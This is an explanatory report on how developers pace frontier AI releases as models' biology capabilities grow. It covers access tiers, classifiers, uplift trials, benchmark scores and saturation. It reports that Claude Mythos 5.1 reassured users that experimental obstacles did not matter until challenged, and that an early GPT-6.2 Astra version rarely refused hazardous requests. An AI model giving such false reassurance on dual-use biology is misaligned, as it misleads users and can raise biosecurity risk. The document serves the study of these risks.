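# Pacing frontier AI releases as biological capabilities rise

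## What is release pacing, and why does biology raise it?

Release pacing is the practice of choosing when, to whom and in what form to release a new AI model. The choice matters most for developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Typically, a company finishes training a model, tests it, and finds that it answers questions about laboratory biology better than the model the company already sells. The company can then release the new model the same way it released the old one, wait, or release only part of what it has built.

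Developers cannot decide how to pace a release from higher scores alone, because skill in biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used to help or to harm. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) lists faster drug discovery, better vaccines and enzymes for sustainable fuels among the expected benefits, but warns that the same abilities could help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may both ask why an experiment failed, and the developer often cannot tell from the question which of them is asking.

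### What a developer can withhold

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the ways of releasing a model on a line from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, only the developer's own staff can use the model. This prevents outsiders from misusing the model, but also from studying it or benefiting from it. Every model that a developer tests properly before release spends some time in this state.

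A developer can instead limit the model to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, an arrangement known as trusted access. The public gets an older model or none. Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* draws on interviews with more than 20 experts to propose tiers of access based on a tool's risk, with criteria for deciding who counts as a legitimate user. Carter was writing about specialised tools for biologists, but developers of general-purpose models face the same difficulty Carter identifies in weighing security against fair access for responsible scientists. Even with vetting, Solaiman points out, a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users pass their access on.

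A developer can block biology and leave the rest of the model open to everyone. Safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests or answers, stop the exchange or reroute it to a less capable model. Programmers may never notice, but virologists will, because ordinary and dangerous research share much of their vocabulary and many of their methods. In 2025 OpenAI described a milder version, in which the public would by default get high-level explanations of topics such as virology, without the detail a novice would need to act on them. This approach depends on how well the classifiers work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, concludes that such safeguards have improved but remain imperfect.

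Staged release widens access to a model in steps, so it withholds access only temporarily. The steps can run by user group, by subject or over time, and a staged release may begin with vetted biologists and end with the public. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the developer exposes the model to more of the world as evidence of its safety builds up, partly from tests and partly from early, small-scale use. The time between steps is useful only if people use it to look for problems. Solaiman found no standard length for it, and wrote that substantial research needs weeks, months and sometimes years. A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, intending to publish the model later, but the model leaked 12 days after the initial release.

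The leaked files were the model's weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. Some developers publish weights on purpose, and anyone can then download, run and alter these open-weight models. Researchers with small budgets benefit greatly from this. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model much more easily, the developer can hardly monitor how they use it, and nobody can recall the copies. With every other release option, the developer can still close accounts, tighten a filter or withdraw the model after release, although it cannot take back answers already given. Publishing dangerous weights is therefore irreversible, while a company that has been too cautious can correct itself later.

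Pacing a release applies to a model that already exists, while pausing development means not training the next one or halting its training partway. Shevlane and colleagues argued that worrying results from smaller or earlier models should lead a developer to delay a planned training run or pause a current one. They treated deployment as a separate decision about whether, when and how to let people use the resulting model. A company could hold a model back for six months and spend that time training a stronger one. Someone could also steal the unreleased model's weights from the company's computers, so a delay protects the public only to the extent that the company keeps the weights secure.

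### How a test informs the decision

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and it is useful for a release decision only if it starts from that decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) sets out the steps in order: identifying the decision, describing who might cause harm and how, deriving the capability the model would have to supply, and setting the level at which that capability becomes dangerous. If a biology quiz is written without those steps, the people in charge of the release will not know whether its score should worry them.

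The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sorts biological evaluations into three main methods. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that are easy to repeat and compare across models. In red-teaming, people probe a model interactively for harmful abilities or weak safeguards. In controlled studies, one group attempts a task with the model, another attempts it with other resources, and researchers compare the results. Developers run many of these tests before adding safeguards, so that they learn what the model can do without them. They test the safeguards separately. Developers need both kinds of result to decide on a release, since a very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to offer than a moderately capable one with weak safeguards.

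Controlled studies aim to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other available help. Suppose that 40 people who have never baked bread each try to make a loaf. Twenty may only search the web, and eight of them succeed. The other 20 may also ask an AI model, and 13 succeed. The model's uplift is five loaves in 20, or 25 percentage points. If all 20 people in the first group had succeeded, the model could not have provided any uplift, however good its advice was. There would also have been no uplift if nobody had an oven. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) notes that a good recipe book does not turn its reader into a Michelin-starred chef. The reader still lacks what researchers call tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from doing the work by hand.

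The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers who directly test how much AI helps people make a biological weapon risk breaking national security laws and weapons treaties, or publishing something harmful. So they often measure this help, called uplift, on similar but harmless procedures. They then have to judge how far a gain on a harmless task carries over to a harmful one.

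Company policies address uplift through capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer's rules call for stronger safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains why companies chose to measure capability. A threshold based on the probability of catastrophe would address the risk directly, but nobody can estimate that probability reliably. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to check but is a weak guide to biological capability. Measuring capability is a compromise, closer to the risk than computing power and easier to assess than the probability of catastrophe. The companies' biological thresholds are variations on the question of whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have.

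The word "significantly" in that question has no agreed definition, and companies use different baselines. Some compare against the online resources of a fixed past year, others against whatever is available now. In the baking example, if the web searchers could use last year's AI model, this year's would look like a small improvement. The same would be true next year, even as the novices' loaves kept getting better. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes less realistic as the world changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists uplift studies, paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, among the work that researchers need to do.

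For these reasons, crossing a threshold seldom triggers an automatic response. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to use several evaluations, because one result will rarely show that a model has crossed a threshold, and to treat a crossing mainly as a reason for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's policy, the outcome can be a delayed release, limits on who may use the model, or the removal of certain features. Sometimes a test changes the model with little effect on the release date. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, says that SecureBio received OpenAI's model 22 days before launch. An early version, tested with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused one type of hazardous request. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request in the test.

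### Why biology differs from cybersecurity

Developers have faced a similar choice over models that can break into computer systems. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* takes its title from Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies access before any wider release, and they used the time to strengthen their defences. This method suits software in particular because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, so defenders who get the model first can use it to repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

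In cybersecurity, a model's output can be the attack itself, because a model can find a weakness, write code to exploit it and run that code, all inside a computer. Biological harm also requires materials, equipment and laboratory work, which a model's text can't supply. SecureBio concludes that dangerous capability in biology is unlikely to appear as a single clear line and will more likely emerge along a spectrum of uplift. For example, one model might explain a method slightly better than its predecessor, and the next might be better at working out why an experiment failed, with no visible event to mark the change. Evaluators can test whether a model is able to break into a practice network, but they can't lawfully run an equivalent test for a pandemic.

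Researchers disagree about how much protection the physical steps provide. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that AI has so far helped people mainly with digital tasks, and that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier. The danger from a model therefore depends heavily on who uses it, their intent, and their access to laboratories and materials. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), however, argue from their own laboratory experience in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that security planners rely too heavily on would-be attackers' inexperience. OpenAI took a position between the two in 2025, calling physical access a barrier but "not absolute". The disagreement matters for pacing because a developer who trusts the physical barrier can tolerate releasing a much more knowledgeable model.

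If the barrier fails, the harm may spread, because a pathogen that passes between people copies itself with no further effort from whoever released it. Computer worms also spread by themselves, but an engineer can disconnect a machine or send out a patch, and protecting people is harder. SecureBio describes biological risk as favouring the attacker for similar reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that reached the same view and suggested AI might increase the attacker's advantage, but one study is thin support for so general a claim. Still, the developer faces a danger that grows gradually and is hard to measure, with a worst case that could be very large. Early access for defenders also helps less with biological risks than with software flaws. A bank can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, whereas a health service warned of a new biological capability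 has no single flaw to fix.

### History: GPT-2 and the first thresholds

Staged release began with a worry about propaganda and spam. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and OpenAI withheld the full version for fear of malicious use. It released a version with 124 million parameters instead, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, while outside partners studied the risks. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction from academics in the field, some of whom saw nothing special in the model. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had adopted a staged release, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare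 was warranted". By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November it published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers of an extract rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the previous version, and OpenAI counted the small difference in favour of release. The lack of strong evidence of misuse is equally consistent with the caution having worked and with GPT-2 never having needed it.

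OpenAI had made those decisions stage by stage, without setting in advance a level of ability that would stop the process. From 2023, developers began to define such levels in writing and attach safeguards to them. By May 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published frameworks with a biological threshold of the kind the Frontier Model Forum describes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards during 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

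## How fast is biological capability rising, and does it make misuse easier?

Frontier models' scores on biology tests have climbed since early 2025, and on several of the hardest tests the best models now outscore every human expert who has taken them. There is less evidence that the models make misuse easier. Novices do much better at biology problems on a computer when they have a model, but in a laboratory trial of 153 people, novices with a model were no more likely to finish the work than those with only the internet. Experts report that recent models save them time, but they still have to catch the models' mistakes.

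### Written tests of knowledge

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical laboratory knowledge, especially what virologists use to troubleshoot experiments. Its 322 questions, some with images, exclude overtly hazardous material. A correct answer must select every true statement from a list and no false ones, which helps explain why people find the test so hard. Götting and colleagues introduced the test in *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (2025). Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, the best model in that first round, scored 43.8%.

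When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI gave to a limited set of organisations in June, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio measured about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. OpenAI's models gained about eight points in the year to April 2026 and about nine more in the next seven months. GPT-6.2 Astra's score is not strictly comparable with the others because SecureBio left out any questions it refused to answer.

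Anthropic runs its own copy of the test on its Claude models and publishes the results in system cards, which developers release with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. *Section 2*, an online digest of one of these cards, gives scores of 0.483 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.574 for Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April 2026. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 0.58. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky biology requests, while only vetted users can use Mythos.

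SecureBio's World-Class Bio tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold. Its 96 questions require free-form answers, which SecureBio grades against lists of what a good answer must include and must avoid. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5. This was its largest gain on any of SecureBio's four knowledge tests.

GPT-5.6 Sol's nine-point gain over GPT-5.5 is measured from a low starting point. In April, SecureBio scored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 53.2%, below the older GPT-5.4 at 57.2% and GPT-5.2 Pro at 63.2%. Those two older models refused about 16% of the questions, which SecureBio left out of their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about five points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, whose score had a margin of error of nearly four points. The nine-point gain also implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5, six points above the April figure, so a model's score can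 shift noticeably between versions or test set-ups.

| Model | Date | Virology Capabilities Test | World-Class Bio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human virologists (average) | 2025 | 22.1% | – | Götting and colleagues |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | – | Götting and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 48.3% | – | *Section 2* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% | – | *Section 2* |
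| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% | 53.2% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 59% | – | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | 68% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% | – | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% | – | SecureBio |

Comparisons are more reliable between rows from the same tester, because Anthropic and SecureBio run the virology test differently. Models do not outperform experts on every test. On ProtocolQA, a set of questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, OpenAI reported a score of about 44% for its GPT-5.3 Codex, below an expert baseline of 54%.

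### Tests of work on a computer

A model that answers questions well may still be unable to carry out a task. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier models as agents that could take many steps towards a goal and use tools such as a programming environment. The three tasks were designing DNA fragments that fit together, solving a problem about the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot. For comparison, paid biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience tried the same tasks without AI, with up to five hours per task.

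The biologists averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1 on the three tasks, and every model beat the median biologist on all of them. Two models got perfect scores on the robot task in all ten runs. The models did worst on the problem about DNA orders, which has no published method. Liu and colleagues conclude that models apply established methods as well as experts do but are weaker at solving new problems.

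The biologists' scores are a lower standard than they appear. The tasks require both biology and programming, and some biologists understood the science but made coding errors. A biologist and a programmer working together might have done much better. Only nine to 13 biologists completed each task.

Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 model, wrote code for a robot to join pieces of DNA from a commercial kit. A person sent the model photographs of the equipment, loaded its code and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced the right DNA. This is one of the few results in which a model's output led directly to a physical product, although the procedure was standard and the model had the kit's instructions.

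Other tests measure prediction, which matters for designing anything new in biology. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it highlighted a test on a harmless virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had measured whether altered versions of the virus's outer shell assembled properly, and Anthropic's models had to predict the results for 1,000 of them. Dyno had never published the data, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic had not trained the models for the task, but by reasoning alone they made better predictions than a protein language model, a specialised AI system that learns from large collections of protein sequences.

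The test is narrower than that summary suggests. The specialised system was ESM-2, which the testers applied in a simple way, and no human experts tried the task. Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and regards success as necessary but not sufficient to show that a model could help design new viruses. The result still contributed to a release decision, as Anthropic cited it as a reason to send most biology requests in Fable 5 to an older model.

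Dyno's other test, a problem in predicting and designing RNA sequences, does have a human baseline. Since 2018, Dyno has given it to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours, and the models had a similar time limit. Mythos 5.1's predictions scored above the 90th percentile of the human group, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had done about as well.

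### Has progress slowed?

Anthropic's recent results are flatter than OpenAI's. The company described Mythos 5.1's gains in biology over Mythos 5 and Opus 5 as "modest", and the new model's virology score of 0.58 was slightly below Mythos 5's 0.59. That gap is about three of the test's 322 questions, which is too small to tell which model knows more virology. Anthropic had also just updated its copy of the test to suit newer models, and the update changed scores by more than that gap. Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order.

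Results on other measures are similar for Claude. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on a pair of long planning tasks in virology, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 five months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, reports that the two models "differed only modestly" on chemical and biological risks.

SecureBio found mixed results for GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra, with no distinct step change. The newer model gained about three points on virology and a little on a test about human pathogens, but it scored lower on molecular biology and on World-Class Bio. On an agentic test related to the screening of DNA orders, a version without safeguards scored 69.8%, against 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Capability can still rise substantially without a step change, because gains of three points every few months add up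 over a year.

Anthropic released its newest models on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that quotes at length from the system card, describes the biology results as a modest improvement all round. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on a problem involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. The new model helped teams produce more in the time they had, but no team's report, with this model or earlier ones, has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

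Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the more severe of its two chemical and biological thresholds. A model reaches CB-2 when it can stand in for the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. The company already treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have led to a different one. He also doubts that the company's methods would give advance warning if small improvements added up to a dangerous capability.

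Average scores can hide some of the progress. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information about frontier models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. For example, if 80 out of 100 questions no longer separate the leading models, and a new model doubles its correct answers on the other 20 from five to ten, its overall score rises by only five points.

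### What novices can do with a model

The tests so far measure models rather than the people who might misuse them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) studied whether models help beginners in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the study randomly assigned 153 novices either to a group that could use AI models (77 people) or to one that could use only the internet (76 people). The novices attempted five harmless tasks that together modelled a virology workflow.

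Only four of the 77 novices with AI models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the workflow. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The most notable gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, though this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The novices with models also tended to get further through each task.

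Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with models reducing novices' chance of success by about a quarter, and also with models making success more than two and a half times as likely. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within a summer, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) also found a slight, statistically insignificant advantage for novices with AI, but it had only ten participants.

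The results are very different when the work is entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also did better than experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. However, the models scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices must sometimes have asked the wrong question or rejected a correct answer.

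Computer-based studies did not always find such gains. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton and colleagues at RAND compared attack plans that people wrote with and without the models of the time, and found only minimal differences. Some participants struggled because the models refused to help. The contrast between the studies fits the rise in test scores, but it cannot show exactly how much the models have improved, because the studies used different tasks as well as different models.

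### What experts gain

People with training in biology may benefit more from a model's advice than novices, because they can put it into practice and are more likely to notice when it is wrong. OpenAI tested this with GPT-4 in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

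Later trials found bigger effects. In 2025 Anthropic reported that experts who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task as experts with only the internet. In a similar trial in 2026, plans made with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures (errors serious enough to make a plan fail), compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. *Section 2* reports that nobody in that trial produced a complete protocol.

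Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In one case, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a study researchers had carried out but not yet published. SecureBio's experts later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol gave them meaningful help on dual-use tasks, although they still had to make up for the model's limits in judgement.

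Anthropic asked specialists in biology and chemistry to develop harmful scenarios with a version of Mythos 5.1 that had no safety training, then rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. Two chemists judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4.

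The experts' comments explain why the ratings were not higher. Mythos 5.1 was very good at reviewing scientific literature and at high-level planning, but it reassured users that obstacles did not matter until they challenged it. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by about a factor of ten. Users caught more of these errors if they knew how to question the model, and otherwise carried them forward. Anthropic also observed that the model rarely came up with new ideas and tended to return to the same design however people prompted it.

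A separate exercise suggests that a model can narrow the gap between general biologists and specialists. Five teams, each with a biologist and someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams with a specialist in plant diseases scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the other three, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But because all the teams had access to the model, the exercise cannot show how large the gap would have been without it.

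The groups in these exercises were small. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's conclusion depends mostly on human judgements that may have come from fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. It also criticises Anthropic for not asking outside organisations to check the conclusion. With so few raters, one unusually high or low score can change the overall result, and the chemists' scores ranged from 0 to 3.

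### Why these results can all be true

High scores on written tests and large gains for novices on computer-based tasks are compatible with no clear gain in the laboratory, because each kind of study measures a different part of the work. A written test gives the model a clear question to answer. A novice using a model has to work out what to ask and recognise a bad answer. In a laboratory, the novice also has to do the work by hand, which requires the tacit knowledge that Rodriguez, Mak and Admans describe.

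Long procedures make the difference larger, because a person has to succeed at every step. Suppose novices with a search engine attempt a five-step procedure. They have a 60% chance of getting through each of the first four steps and a 10% chance at the last, which depends on manual skill. If the steps are independent, about 1.3% of the novices will finish. If a model raises the chance at each of the first four steps to 80% but doesn't help with the last, the share who finish more than triples, to about 4.1%. In a group of 77, about three people would finish instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model could therefore give real help that a trial of this size would not detect, and almost everyone who used it would still fail.

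The studies also cover different models. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025, when the best virology scores were far below GPT-6.2 Astra's 61%. Their results hold for the models they used, but nobody has shown that novices would do equally badly with the models of late 2026. Higher scores don't prove that novices would do better either, since a more knowledgeable model may not help much with the manual steps.

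Expert ratings provide information about a different group of users. An expert asks better questions than a novice and catches more mistakes, but also has less to learn. Even with a median rating of 2, the benefit could therefore be larger for a trained biologist moving into an unfamiliar field, as the crop disease exercise suggests. This would be worrying because such a person already has the laboratory skills that the novices needed but lacked. However, the published laboratory trials have all tested novices.

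### From test scores to real-world risk

Records of actual misuse are hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on five users whose activity had concerned the company. We cannot tell from this count how many others the company missed, whether any of the five could have carried out an attack, or whether Claude told them anything they could not have found elsewhere. A higher count next year could reflect an increase in dangerous users or better detection.

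*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) draws on hundreds of papers to examine how far biosecurity evaluations are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years. The evaluations are far from such an estimate because it would require many facts that no test of a model can supply: how many people want to cause harm, what skills and materials they have, and how often safeguards or the police would stop them. It would also depend on how much a model adds at each stage to the help those people already have, which uplift trials have only begun to measure.

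Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reaches a similar conclusion after examining the tests that eight AI developers reported. Even the benchmarks that focus on practical laboratory skills leave out many complications of real work, so it is uncertain what a near-perfect score would mean. GPT-6.2 Astra's three-point gain on virology, for example, shows that the model answers more questions correctly than its predecessor did. That gain might matter to a trained virologist with a laboratory but make very little difference to someone who has never cultured cells.

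## Why do evaluation results go out of date?

An evaluation result describes one version of a model, working with certain tools, on a certain date. It goes out of date when developers release a stronger model, when users learn to get more out of the old one, or when the test can no longer distinguish weak models from strong ones. In 2026 this usually took months, and in one case about a week. A finding that a model can do something dangerous generally stays true, but a new release or even a better prompt may overturn a finding that it can't.

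### Models outgrow the tests

A test saturates when models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI documented how quickly this happens in a review of eight developers' biological evaluations, published soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the published question sets. By the time of the review, they had overtaken the experts and were approaching full marks on most of these sets.

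Two of the three published tests that developers used most had largely saturated. These were LAB-Bench, which covers general research tasks such as reading figures and spotting errors in procedures, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, whose questions reminded Epoch AI of a science quiz. The third, the Virology Capabilities Test, was less saturated, and Epoch AI considered it the most informative.

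A test can stop informing decisions long before models reach perfect scores. Anthropic calls a virology score notable if it reaches 0.221, the average for human experts. Its recent models score more than twice that, so evaluators learn nothing about the newest one when it passes this threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, well short of a perfect score, but nobody has established which score in between would signal danger. Anthropic's two long planning tasks in virology have the same problem, because Mythos Preview had already passed the 0.80 threshold on both in April.

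Epoch AI points out that low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A model that cannot answer questions about laboratory problems probably adds little to the risk, but one that answers them well might help an attacker a great deal or hardly at all. These tests therefore become less useful as models' scores rise.

Questions can also leak into the text that developers train on, or contain accidental clues to the answers. To detect leaks, SecureBio keeps some questions private, regularly runs models on them, and compares the results with scores on the questions it has shared. It has also written a second version of the virology test that is harder to beat with shortcuts. SecureBio reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so shortcuts probably do not explain its high score.

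Developers respond to saturation by writing new tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several recent ones. For one, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published, and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The model cannot have read the answers, but later models could once the academics publish. The test also has too few results to detect a small improvement reliably. And because it is new, its scores cannot show how fast the ability is growing until OpenAI runs older models on it.

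For many other evaluations, outsiders cannot tell whether the results are out of date because they do not know what the tests measured. Epoch AI cites a Claude Opus 4 trial in which Anthropic set its level of concern at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people averaged 25%, which put the level of concern at 125%. Anthropic had not published the range of the scale, so readers could not tell whether anyone could score that high. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information about whether they tested for biological risk. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Opus 4, because the available tests could not rule out the danger.

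### An old model can learn new tricks

A test records what a model achieved with the prompts, tools and computing budget its testers gave it. Other people may later give the same model better prompts and tools, or more computing power. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* makes this argument about specialised biology software. Many such programs require expertise in both biology and computing, because users must choose the right program, prepare its inputs and interpret its outputs. AI agents can increasingly do this for them. Evaluators who test the agent and the software separately may therefore miss abilities that the two have together, and a program released in December can change what a model released in June can do. The Forum supports this with early tests of whether agents can choose and operate biological tools. It does not measure any model before and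 after such a change, so the size of the effect is unclear.

In Anthropic's own exercises, teams who spent 16 hours working with Mythos 5.2 reported significant operational problems. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic attributes some of these problems to its products and the way the model used tools, and not necessarily to the model's ability. If Anthropic fixes them, later teams could get further with the same model.

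A small budget can have a similar effect. In the RNA prediction task described earlier, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* prices those tokens at $50 and puts the pay of comparable scientists at about $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They suspect that a larger budget would have raised the model's score, and ask Anthropic to publish results at several budgets. Those results would show how much a well-funded user could improve on the published score.

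### The tested version and the launched version

Developers often keep changing a model while testers are working on it. Anthropic states in its summary of findings on Mythos 5.1 that it ran all the evaluations on the final version, but according to its detailed account, the experts generally worked with an earlier version that had no safety training. Several of the automated scores also came from that version, because refusals would have lowered the results. Anthropic calls the earlier version representative, which may well be right, but readers have to trust its judgement.

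Outside testers depend on the developer to tell them which version of a model will launch. SecureBio received several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol during its assessment. For simplicity, it presented results for the version it had been told was representative of the launch model. If a developer releases a different version after the tests, the published scores describe a model that nobody outside the company will use.

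### When testers stop trusting a test

Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio test related to the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. It included the test in September's system card for completeness, but it increasingly doubts that a good score means the DNA designs would work in a living system. The automatic grading can reject valid answers and accept ones that would fail. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of the test's ten targets, far short of the level Anthropic had defined as a low concern.

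Retiring a poor test is sensible, but it changes the meaning of the old results. If a high score was never good evidence of danger, past low scores can't be treated as good evidence of safety either. Readers also lose a series of scores that let them compare one model with the next.

Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. Any earlier finding that a model fell below the threshold was based on the old wording and needs to be checked against the new wording.

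### New models arrive before studies of old ones

Anthropic released major models on 9 June, 24 July, 1 September and 9 November 2026, at intervals of 45, 39 and 69 days. The sequence starts with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic also released Sonnet 5 during the first interval and Opus 5.5 during the last.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Days since previous release | Compared with Anthropic's best earlier models |
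|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | – | More capable |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 21 | No advance |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 24 | Not more capable overall |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 39 | Better on most tests |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 | About level on most work |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 48 | Improved |

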